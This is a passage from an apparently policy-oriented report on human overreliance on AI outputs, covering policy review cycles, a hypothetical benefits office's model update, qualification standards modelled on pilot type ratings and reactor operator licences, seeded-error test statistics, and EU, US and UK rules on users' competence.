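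Holding people accountable for their results can reduce overreliance, but the evidence is mixed. Accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' experiment. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias among people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that the effect depends on what people are accountable for. A quota makes a reviewer accountable for speed, which gives her no reason to check more carefully.

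### Keeping the policy up to date

Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations design policies to suit a system's capabilities and their own priorities, review them regularly, and update them as the technology changes. They warn that overreliance and poor outcomes are more likely when an organisation's rules for using a system do not match its goals.

They do not give a procedure for this. One possible procedure is a six-step maintenance cycle, with each step addressing a weakness in how the Army managed Patriot.

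| Step | What the organisation does | What happened with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | Makes one person responsible for the policy, with authority to stop the use | The contractor, developers and testers all overlooked or played down the crews' problems |
| Record permitted uses | Lists the tasks, settings and users that the policy covers | The automatic mode went from forbidden to default |
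| Set review triggers | Reviews the policy after a new version, a new task or an incident | Success against missiles in 1991 led to wider trust in the automatic mode |
| Sample decisions | Rechecks a random selection, including outputs that staff accepted | Assessments covered routine drills, not judgment |
| Track overrides with outcomes | Records each override and later finds out whether it was right | The Army did not act on reports of near misses in 1991 |
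| Revise or withdraw | Changes the rules or stops the use | The Air Force restricted Patriot only after the second shootdown |

An organisation that tracks overrides also needs to check a sample of the system's outputs, because an override log leaves out every error that staff accepted. Fewer overrides could mean that the system has improved or that staff are checking less, and neither the log nor an approval rate is enough to tell which.

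The cycle is an untested proposal, and it takes time away from other work. If a supplier updates its model every week, reviews could become constant, so an organisation might use a short standard test for minor updates and save the full review for larger ones. It would also need a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes.

### One model update in a benefits office

A hypothetical office decides 10,000 benefit claims a month, 9,000 from employees and 1,000 from self-employed people. An AI model reads each claimant's documents and recommends a decision, which a caseworker accepts or overrides. The head of claims is responsible for the policy on using the model. The policy allows its use for both groups, but only while no more than 6% of the model's recommendations are wrong for either group. It also requires a review of every new version of the model.

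The supplier announces a version that reduces wrong recommendations from 5% to 3.2%. Before the owner switches, experienced staff establish the right answers for 200 closed claims from each group, and the owner then runs both versions on those claims.

| Claimants | Old version wrong | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Self-employed | 10 of 200 (5%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |

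The supplier's average is correct. Employees make up 90% of claims, so the average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14% = 3.2%. But the update would increase wrong recommendations for self-employed people from 50 to 140 a month. Caseworkers might also check less carefully after hearing that the new version is better. If they caught 60% of these errors before the update and 30% after it, the number they missed would rise from 20 to 98 a month.

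The owner permits the new version only for employees' claims. The supplier is withdrawing the old version, so caseworkers must decide self-employed claims without the model. If each of those claims takes 25 minutes longer, the office needs about 417 extra hours a month, or roughly three full-time caseworkers. An owner who cannot obtain that time cannot, in practice, withdraw the model.

After a month, the owner finds that overrides on employees' claims have fallen by 69%, from 360 to 110. Wrong recommendations should have fallen by only 60%, so the caseworkers may be checking less. Colleagues recheck all 110 overrides and find that 85 were right. They also recheck a random sample of 300 of the 8,890 recommendations that caseworkers accepted, and find three errors. If the sample is representative of the month, caseworkers missed about 89 errors and caught 85, or 49% of the total, down from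 60% under the old version.

However, three errors are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 2.9% of accepted recommendations, or 18 to 257 missed errors, so caseworkers may have caught between 25% and 82% of errors. The owner can combine several months of samples, or get a quicker answer by testing caseworkers with deliberately planted errors.

Appeals would not settle the question either, because people the office wrongly refuses may appeal, but people who receive too much have little reason to. If the owner counted only successful appeals, caseworkers would learn that approving a claim is always safer.

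Two months later, the supplier offers a fix for self-employed claims. The owner tests it on a new set of closed claims, because the supplier has seen the 28 earlier failures and may have corrected only those.

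## What a qualification standard for users would contain

The head of claims in the benefits office could plant errors to test whether caseworkers still catch the model's mistakes, but would then have to decide what score is good enough and what to do about anyone who falls short. A qualification standard settles both before people start relying on the system. Kahn and colleagues recommend such standards but don't describe one, so the details have to come from professions that already test the people who supervise machines.

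### What CSET proposes

Kahn and colleagues recommend an effort to "create and maintain qualification standards for user understanding". They say system developers and vendors "must" invest in clear communication about their systems, while organisations and governments "may need" to create qualification or requalification regimes that suit the technology and its use. The weaker statement about organisations and governments appears only in the brief's conclusion, while the executive summary gives the same recommendation but mentions only the developers' duty. The conclusion also notes that users' misunderstandings sometimes arose because a system had recently changed.

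They call their recommendations a starting point, and this one leaves four questions open.

- Who has to qualify? The answer could be everyone who opens a chatbot, or only people whose approval affects somebody else.
- What does the test measure? "User understanding" suggests knowledge, but the pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning could state the correct rule on a questionnaire.
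- Who certifies the result? The developer knows the system best but wants customers, and an employer wants its staff at work.
- What happens to a person who fails? A standard with no consequences is only advice, while one that costs people their jobs will meet resistance.

### Type ratings for pilots

A type rating qualifies a pilot to command one type of aircraft. In the United States, pilots need one for large aircraft, jets, powered-lift aircraft and any other aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration specifies, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements*. Requirements are lighter for simpler aircraft. For example, a pilot needs only training and a one-time logbook endorsement from an instructor to fly an aeroplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower.

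The same rules require model-specific training for any aircraft with "simplified flight controls". An aircraft designed to be easier to fly can therefore require extra training, presumably because pilots cannot learn from ordinary controls what the simplified ones will do.

The FAA's *AC 120-53C* (2025) describes a board that evaluates aircraft and sets the minimum training, checks and recent experience their pilots need. The board also sets "differences training" for pilots who move between related aircraft, and grades the differences by level. Level E differences normally justify a separate type rating, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2006). Changed displays and switch positions put one version of the Boeing 767 at Level D, according to the Federal Register (2007). Through Level D, the FAA usually gives pilots credit for their experience on the related model.

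Pilots also have to keep proving their ability. To command a jet or an aircraft that needs more than one pilot, a pilot must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months (Flying, *What Does a Pilot Require To Remain Current in an Aircraft*) and one in that type of aircraft in the past 24 months (Angle of Attack's copy of the rule, *Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Check for Multi-Crew and Turbojet Aircraft*). Airlines follow separate rules with their own checks (LegalFix reprints the exemption). Before carrying other people, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the previous 90 days, in the same type if it requires a rating (Code of Federal Regulations, *Recent flight experience*).

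This system did not protect the pilots of the 737 MAX, because they could not be trained for a difference that the manufacturer had not described. The FAA's board must now include airline pilots of varying experience, from American and foreign carriers, when it evaluates training for new airliners (Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*). This change matters for AI because a trial with ordinary pilots can show whether crews respond to a fault as the manufacturer assumes.

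### Licences for reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who operates the controls of a nuclear power reactor or directs those who do. *Operators' Licenses*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires candidates to take a written examination that samples 14 subjects. One subject is the plant's control and safety systems, including how they fail and which of their functions are automatic. Candidates then take an operating test, which samples 13 kinds of task during a walk through the plant and usually in a simulator. The tasks include interpreting alarms and controlling the reactor in an emergency.

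The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* requires candidates to score at least 80% on the written examination, with no rounding up, and to pass every part of the whole examination. The NRC's *Operator and Senior Operator License Examination Criteria for Passing Grade* (1984) records that the agency adopted the 80% mark, along with a minimum of 70% in each category, after the Three Mile Island accident. According to NRC slides on the 2021 revision, a candidate who makes more than one critical mistake in the simulator fails, regardless of the rest of their performance.

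Two of the simulator rules are directly relevant to overreliance. If a candidate recognises a crew member's mistake but does not correct it, the examiner may conclude that the candidate agrees with it. If a colleague corrects a candidate's mistake, the mistake still counts against the candidate. A test for AI users could apply the first rule to someone who notices a wrong output and approves it anyway.

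A licence covers one plant and only the controls it lists. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. To stay active, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job.

Operators are retested for as long as they hold a licence. At least every two years they repeat a requalification programme that includes a written examination, and they take an operating test every year. In the programme they practise for faults such as the failure of an automatic control system, and it must keep them informed of changes to the plant's design and procedures. If an operator fails, the NRC can require more training, and proof of its completion, before the operator returns to work. A new applicant who fails must wait two months to reapply, six months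 after a second failure, and two years after each further failure.

Plant owners may write the examinations and mark the written part, but the NRC must approve the questions in advance and can take over the whole process. This is one way to divide the work of certification, with the employer supplying detailed knowledge of the plant and the regulator checking that the test is hard enough. Some details may soon change, since the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced plans to revise these rules and add new ones for advanced reactors and microreactors.

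### A standard for benefits caseworkers

Both regimes specify which system a person may use, what the person must know and do, how long the qualification lasts, and what happens when the system changes. They also depend on the person's authority to act. Kahn and colleagues reproduce an FAA summary of Boeing's design principles, one of which makes the pilot "the final authority for the operation of the airplane". A reactor operator has to know when he or she is responsible for activating the emergency plan.

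The benefits office could combine these parts as follows.

| Part | The office's rule | Model for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covers caseworkers who accept or override the model's recommendations on employees' claims | A reactor licence covers one plant and named controls |
| Required knowledge | Caseworkers know where the model makes most errors and which claims they must decide without it | Reactor operators study how control systems fail |
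| Demonstrated performance | Caseworkers catch at least 17 of 20 seeded errors and wrongly override no more than 8 of 80 correct recommendations, at normal working speed | Reactor operators take a simulator test |
| Authority to override | Caseworkers can reject any recommendation without a supervisor's permission, but must record a reason | Boeing's pilots have the final say |
| Expiry | The qualification lasts 12 months and lapses after 90 days without using the model | Pilots need annual checks and recent flights |
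| Retesting after a change | Caseworkers take a new test before using a version that makes different kinds of error | Pilots take differences training |

Experienced staff would prepare the test from closed claims and establish the right answers independently of the model. Another office would mark it, so that no manager had to choose between failing a caseworker and clearing a backlog. A caseworker who failed could still decide claims without the model. She would practise on the kinds of error she had missed and retake the test with different claims a month later.

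The test does not measure whether caseworkers can still decide a claim unaided. Airlines address the same problem by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The office could give every caseworker a few claims each week with the recommendation hidden, to both preserve and measure the skill.

### Twenty seeded errors

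A test with few errors can pass a poor reviewer or fail a good one by luck. If a caseworker catches each error with probability *r*, and the errors are equally hard and independent, her chance of passing is

P(pass) = sum over *k* = 17 to 20 of C(20, *k*) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* errors she catches. The table compares this test with one twice as long and with the same pass mark of 85%.

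| Share of errors the caseworker catches | Chance of catching 17 of 20 | Chance of catching 34 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 80% | 41% | 29% |
| 70% | 11% | 2% |

On a test with 20 errors, about one in eight good caseworkers fails and one in nine weak caseworkers passes. The longer test mainly helps to exclude weak caseworkers. But if the short test also includes 80 correct recommendations and each claim takes 12 minutes, it would take 20 hours, or nearly three working days, and the longer test would take 40 hours.

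Retakes undo some of this protection. A caseworker who catches 70% of errors has an 11% chance of passing a single test but a 29% chance of passing at least one of three, even if she learns nothing in between. The NRC reduces this problem by making candidates wait longer before each new attempt and requiring evidence of further training. A single retake is still worth allowing, because it raises the chance that a caseworker who catches 90% of errors qualifies from 87% to 98%.

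The choice of errors matters as much as their number. A person with the detection rates in Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment would pass about half the time if all 20 errors were misspelt or invented numbers, and almost never if detecting them all required knowledge of the reporting rules. The office should therefore seed the test with mistakes the model has actually made, in roughly the same proportions.

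The standard could also treat some errors as critical, such as wrongly stopping a disabled claimant's only income. Suppose that five of the 20 errors are critical and a caseworker can miss no more than one of them. For a caseworker who catches 90% of all errors, the chance of passing would fall from 87% to 83%. That seems a small drawback if the rule excludes people who miss few errors but miss the most serious ones.

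### Why the test needs correct outputs

A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 20 errors. The test includes 80 correct recommendations to detect this, and they need a separate pass mark. If the office only added up the right answers, a caseworker who approved everything would score 80 out of 100, which is the NRC's pass mark for written examinations.

The next table gives the chances of passing for five caseworkers, assuming that their results on the two kinds of recommendation are independent.

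| Caseworker | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Passes on errors | Passes on correct outputs | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 87% | 98% | 85% |
| Inattentive | 70% | 5% | 11% | 98% | 11% |
| Too suspicious | 95% | 20% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The limit of eight wrong overrides hardly affects the careful caseworker but excludes nearly everyone as suspicious as the third caseworker. An office that thought a missed error far worse than an unnecessary override could raise the limit. It should also vary the number of errors from one test to the next, because a candidate who knows there are exactly 20 can stop looking after finding the twentieth.

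### Errors are rarer at work

One in five recommendations in the test is wrong, compared with perhaps one in 50 at work. A caseworker will probably catch a smaller share of the errors at work than in the test, even if she is just as capable and conscientious. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why.

Suppose that each recommendation gives her a certain level of suspicion, and that she overrides it when this level passes a threshold. Suspicion varies around an average of 0 for correct recommendations and *d* for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Some correct recommendations therefore look worse than some wrong ones. The threshold that does the least expected harm is

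threshold = *d* ÷ 2 + ln[((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (*B* ÷ *A*)] ÷ *d*

where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *A* is the harm of a missed error and *B* is the harm of a wrong override. Let *d* be 2.93 and let a missed error be 2.35 times as harmful as a wrong override. When 20% of recommendations are wrong, as in the test, the best threshold is 1.64. She then catches 90% of the errors and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations. When 2% are wrong, the best threshold is 2.50, and she catches only 66% of the errors and overrides 0.6% of the correct ones.

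Her ability to tell good recommendations from bad, *d*, has not changed. She objects less often because most of the claims that look slightly odd at work turn out to be fine. But someone who catches 90% of errors has an 87% chance of passing the test, while someone who catches 66% has about a 6% chance. The test therefore measures her ability but overestimates how often she will object to errors at work.

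Two other differences widen the gap. A candidate knows that an examiner will mark her answers, and she has only reviewing to do that day, whereas at work other tasks also need her attention. Her attention also lapses when errors are rare, as Bainbridge described, which would lower *d* itself.

The office can measure performance at work by planting errors among real claims. If it planted one in every 100 claims, a caseworker who reviews 700 claims a month would see 20 planted errors in just under three months. The office would have to catch any planted error she approved before it affected a claimant, and it should tell staff that it plants errors. Planting errors also raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 3%, so the results would still be a little too favourable.

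### Related proposals

Some recent proposals include parts of such a standard without calling it a licence. A partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argued in Business Today that reviewing AI is a competence that employers should define, assess and develop like any other. Reviewers would practise on libraries of cases with deliberately inserted errors, and employers would track how often reviewers intervene and how consistently they treat similar cases. The proposal is an opinion and has no trial to support it. It recommends using the results to support reviewers rather than punish them, so it is more a training scheme than a condition for doing the job.

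Some employers use seniority instead of a test. The Straits Times reported that Amazon has required junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This is quick to introduce, and senior engineers are more likely to recognise a bad change. But experience did not protect the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' research from omission errors, and a senior engineer who approves changes all day has the same reasons to skim as anyone else.

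Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, proposes testing the person and the system together. In a commentary for Federal News Network, she writes that developers of safety-critical AI must demonstrate that representative users can detect the AI's deficiencies and take control in time. She wants developers to improve the interface based on any deficiencies the tests reveal. Such a test would come before any examination of individuals, because it would show whether an ordinary trained person can do the job. Endsley also calls for further training whenever a system's capabilities change.

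### Whether qualified people would make fewer errors

Training has a mixed record of reducing overreliance, which is a reason to doubt that qualifying users would achieve much. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in using AI, and flawed AI advice still affected their diagnoses.

A performance test, however, can reduce missed errors even if the training before it has no effect, because it screens out many of the people who miss the most. Suppose that half of an office's caseworkers catch 90% of errors and the other half catch 70%, so the average caseworker misses 20%. If the test passes 87% of the first group and 11% of the second, those who pass miss about 12% of errors on average, a reduction of nearly two-fifths.

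That benefit arises only if people who do better in the test also do better at work, which the office can check with hidden errors. The office also needs enough staff, because 51% of the caseworkers in this example fail. If the rest had to review every claim, they would have about half as long for each one and might miss more errors than before.

The existing regimes cannot show how much difference a licence makes. Every operator of an American power reactor has one, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison, and the NRC raised its pass mark in response to an accident rather than experimental evidence. An organisation with many offices could get better evidence by introducing a standard in a randomly chosen half of them and comparing how many wrong outputs staff accepted in each half.

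### Cost and exclusion

Full licensing is expensive. In 2011, ten people took the NRC's examinations for senior operators at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. They came from a class of 20 that had begun preparing nearly two years earlier, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*. Few employers could afford anything similar for a program that summarises documents, and people who learn slowly or find examinations hard could lose access to a tool that would help them.

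Aviation matches the requirement to the risk, from a logbook endorsement to a type rating with annual checks. An AI standard could do the same and exempt people who use a system only for their own affairs. The caseworkers' test takes 20 hours, or 1.25% of a working year of 1,600 hours. This is probably reasonable for staff whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent, but would be excessive for someone who uses AI to draft invitations.

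A shortage of candidates may be harder to solve. The Business Today article points out that junior credit analysts and claims specialists used to develop judgment by doing the work and having others correct it, and that employers often automate this work first. A strict standard would then require experience that fewer people could get. The article proposes rotating staff through hands-on work, which would help but give up some of the savings from automation.

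### Systems without a fixed task

A pilot's examiner knows what the aircraft is for, but a chatbot may draft a letter, analyse a contract and suggest a dose of medicine within an hour. No set of 100 test cases could represent everything its users might ask, and someone who reliably catches its errors in contracts may still accept its suggestion of a dangerous dose.

An organisation can avoid much of this problem by qualifying people for a particular use instead of a product. The reactor licence is again a model, since it names the controls an operator may operate. A hospital could qualify a doctor to use a chatbot for summarising patients' records and test her on summaries. She would need a separate qualification to use the same chatbot for choosing drugs.

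Aviation also has a precedent for equipment that people use in many settings. Pilots who wear night-vision goggles need specific training in them, whatever aircraft they fly. The training covers the goggles' limitations, how to interpret what they show, and what to do in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. A short general course on AI could play a similar role, with added tests for particular uses. But unlike goggles, a chatbot has more uses than anyone can foresee, so any standard would leave out some harmful overreliance, especially among people using chatbots at home.

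### Models that change faster than tests

If the office's supplier released a new version every month, repeating the 20-hour test each time would take up 15% of a caseworker's working year. Aviation regulators struggle to keep their rules current even though aircraft change far more slowly. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on pilot training, found that the agency's guidance on differences between aircraft did not reflect changes in training methods and flight simulators. The current version of that guidance dates from September 2025.

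The office could limit the burden of retesting as differences training does, by basing the amount on what has changed for the user. It already runs each new version on closed claims before release. If the errors were of the same kinds as the previous version's and no more frequent, a written notice would be enough. If the model made a new kind of error, caseworkers would take a short test on that kind alone. Only a new task or a redesigned display would require the full test.

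Short tests are less reliable, however. If the pass mark is eight out of ten seeded errors, a caseworker who catches 70% of errors has a 38% chance of passing, compared with 11% on the full test. The office could make up for this by planting more errors in her daily work for the first few weeks.

This approach works only if the supplier announces changes and lets customers keep the old version until their staff are ready. If a supplier replaces the model without notice, users may be relying on a system that nobody has tested them on. An organisation that cannot get these terms should probably not use the model for decisions that require a qualified reviewer.

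### Blame and the "moral crumple zone"

A certificate could also make it easier to blame the user. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, she argued that this person may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

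A qualification could reinforce this. After a harmful decision, the office could point out that its caseworker had passed a test on that kind of error. If the real cause was that the office had given her seven minutes for a check that takes 12, this argument would obscure it. The developer could also argue that a qualified user should have noticed the fault, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would correct for MCAS.

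A standard can reduce this danger by placing duties on organisations as well as users. Reactor licensing does this to some extent by requiring the plant's owner to run an approved requalification programme and maintain an accurate simulator. In the benefits office, a caseworker's certificate could be valid only while the office gives her as much time per claim as she had in the test, protects her right to override the system, and passes on what the supplier discloses about errors. If the office broke one of these conditions, it could not use the certificate to show that the fault was hers.

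The results can also help the office find the cause of failures. If one caseworker out of 15 fails, she probably needs more practice. If ten fail on the same kinds of error, the cause is more likely to be the model, its display or the training, and the office should stop using the model for the affected claims until it knows which.

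## What laws and official rules now require of users' competence

Most European, American and British rules on AI require organisations to train the people who use it, or to choose competent ones, but let the organisations decide what counts as competent. None would require the benefits office to test its caseworkers with seeded errors. The European Union has gone furthest in addressing overreliance in law, but the most relevant duties do not apply yet.

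### Oversight of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores borrowers. The Act's list also includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so it would cover the benefits office if that were in the EU. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority.

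Article 14 governs the provider's design. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the provider must enable them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
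- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The second item is unusual because few laws name a psychological bias, but it requires only awareness of that bias. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning to caseworkers not to trust the model too much is enough, although the airline pilots described earlier knew the right rule and still broke it. On a stricter reading, people who miss most of a system's errors cannot oversee it "effectively", so the provider would have to measure how many they catch. No court has had to choose between these readings, since the article does not yet apply.

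In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this provision's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can improve the display but does not set the caseworkers' quota. They propose that technical standards for the Act refer to current research on the bias.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately verified it, though the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate verification matters because, as the Vincennes case showed, several people may agree without having checked independently.

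Article 26(2) sets the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. This is the closest EU law comes to a qualification standard. An office would probably fail on authority if its caseworkers could review the model's recommendations but needed a supervisor's permission to reject one. It might fail on support if it gave them seven minutes for a check that takes 12.

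However, the article does not define "necessary". It sets no test, pass mark or renewal date and requires no certificate. The deployer judges its own staff, and an authority might examine that judgment only after something has gone wrong. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). Member states decide how far they can fine public bodies such as a benefits office.

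### From ensuring literacy to supporting it

Article 4 covers every kind of AI system, including ordinary chatbots used at work. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who used AI on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the full definition).

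The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

The three institutions that negotiated the change disagreed about who should have the duty. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wanted to take it away from companies. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called the duty an "unspecified obligation" and would have had the Commission and national governments foster literacy instead. The Council, which represents those governments, accepted this approach. Parliament did not, and voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, for a position that kept a duty on companies, according to its *Simplification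 of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The table is based on the drafts that the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets side by side.

| Text | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original Act, 2024 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, as far as they can |
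| Commission, November 2025 | Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level |
| Council, March 2026 | Commission and member states | The same, with a reminder that separate training duties apply to high-risk systems |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy, with no guaranteed level |
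| Final text, July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the development of literacy, with no guaranteed level |

Parliament's position on who has the duty therefore prevailed, and the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the final text follows Parliament's wording almost word for word. The negotiators dropped the Council's reminder about high-risk systems, but this does not affect Article 26(2). They also replaced the official guidance Parliament wanted with a requirement that the Commission publish practical examples.

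The European Union explains in the preamble that strict obligations to ensure sufficient knowledge of AI did not suit every kind of organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. The complaint is reasonable, because the rule covered both a hospital's diagnostic software and a shop's translation program. Relaxing the rule may also reduce safety only modestly, since Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggested that general knowledge of AI is weak protection against overreliance.

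The old duty was also less demanding than it sounds. It required organisations only to do their best, and the Commission had already told them that they did not have to measure employees' knowledge. A regulator could once have objected that caseworkers knew too little, but now it has to object to the measures their office took, such as showing everyone the same general video. Article 4 still requires organisations to take account of what their staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people it affects.

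Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, concludes that organisations will in practice document their training but need not certify anyone's competence. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for the Act, gives similar advice in *AI literacy*. It requires no standard course, external certificate, AI officer or regular advance checks by the authorities. But it recommends keeping good records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed.

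This gives employers a reason to record who attended a course, though attendance does not show that anyone can catch an error. It may even discourage testing. If half of the office's caseworkers failed a test and kept using the model, the results would help a claimant prove that the office knew about the problem.

### When the high-risk duties begin

Articles 14 and 26(2) will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, education and public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendment postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when it decided that technical standards and other support were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

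Many systems will be exempt from these duties for longer, because a system on the market before the relevant date is covered only once its design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the amendment that this exemption also applies to later units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

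Suppose the benefits office began using its model in 2026. If the design stayed the same, the office would not have to assign competent overseers under Article 26(2) until August 2030. If the supplier significantly changed the design in January 2028, the duty would begin then. A private employer with an unchanged system would have no deadline. The rule makes some sense for safety, since users' knowledge is most likely to be out of date after a redesign. But it gives organisations a reason to keep old systems, and it will be hard to distinguish a significant change from a routine monthly update.

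Other users are outside these duties. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and it places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal activities, so it would not have applied to Patriot crews or to somebody asking a chatbot for advice at home. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the Act's oversight articles do not apply to them directly. The amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery rules, drawing on the Act's design requirements, which include Article 14, but it does not have to draw on Article 26. A factory might therefore get a machine designed for human oversight without a matching duty to choose a competent overseer.

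For medical devices and similar products, the Commission can limit the Act's design requirements where another EU law gives equal or better protection. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent people.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, a standard on human oversight, logging and transparency. Delays to such standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties in July 2026. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the design requirements it covers. This presumption does not cover the deployer's duties. A supplier could therefore use a finished standard to design the caseworkers' screen, but following it would not prove that the caseworkers were competent.

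### American agencies, weapons and a voluntary framework

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The closest rule for the benefits office is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget sent to federal agencies in April 2025, replacing one from the previous administration. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. One of these practices is adequate "human training and assessment", under which agencies must ensure that operators can interpret the system's output and act on it appropriately.

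The memorandum goes a step beyond Article 4 of the AI Act because it requires an "assessment", and an agency that only shows its staff a video has not assessed them. But the agency chooses the method and the standard, so either a ten-question quiz or a test with 100 recommendations and 20 deliberately inserted errors could count.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is a more useful sanction than a fine because it removes the risk. However, the agency largely judges its own compliance. The memorandum also binds only federal agencies, but state governments decide many American benefit claims, including those for unemployment insurance.

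Military weapons have separate rules. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to readily understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Such procedures address the kind of confusion that contributed to the second Patriot shootdown in 2003.

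The directive requires the armed services to establish training and review it periodically. Operators and commanders must understand the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. This requirement addresses the criticism that the Army trained Patriot crews in rote drills. The directive also requires new tests of the weapon after its software changes, but it sets no interval for retesting operators, although a service can set one in its own rules.

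The directive requires special approval by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, but not for operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against very fast attacks. Patriot and Aegis can both work this way. Their crews still need training, which matters more for these systems because nobody outside the service has to review the weapon first.

Outside government, the main American reference is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. Under item MAP 3.4, organisations should define, assess and document processes for "operator and practitioner proficiency" with an AI system, along with relevant standards and certifications. Suggested steps in the accompanying playbook include identifying the skills operators need, writing training materials on the system's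 known limits, and developing procedures to certify people to operate it in a defined context.

That last suggestion is very close to the qualification standard Kahn and colleagues recommend, and it ties the certificate to a particular use, as a reactor licence does. But NIST lets each organisation decide the content, and its framework is voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which concern operators' proficiency.

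### British guidance on both kinds of error

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the guidance *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute. The guidance advises organisations to train staff who use an AI system's results to make decisions about people. The training should cover the basics of machine learning, the limits of the technology, and how it can support human judgment without replacing it. It should also teach staff to manage both "automation bias" and "automation-distrust bias", the tendency to give a system's output too little weight.

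A caseworker taught only to avoid overreliance might reject good recommendations, as in the earlier example where a general warning lowered overall accuracy. The guidance therefore improves on Article 14, which mentions only overreliance, by naming both errors. But it recommends training, not a test to show whether a caseworker has found the right balance.

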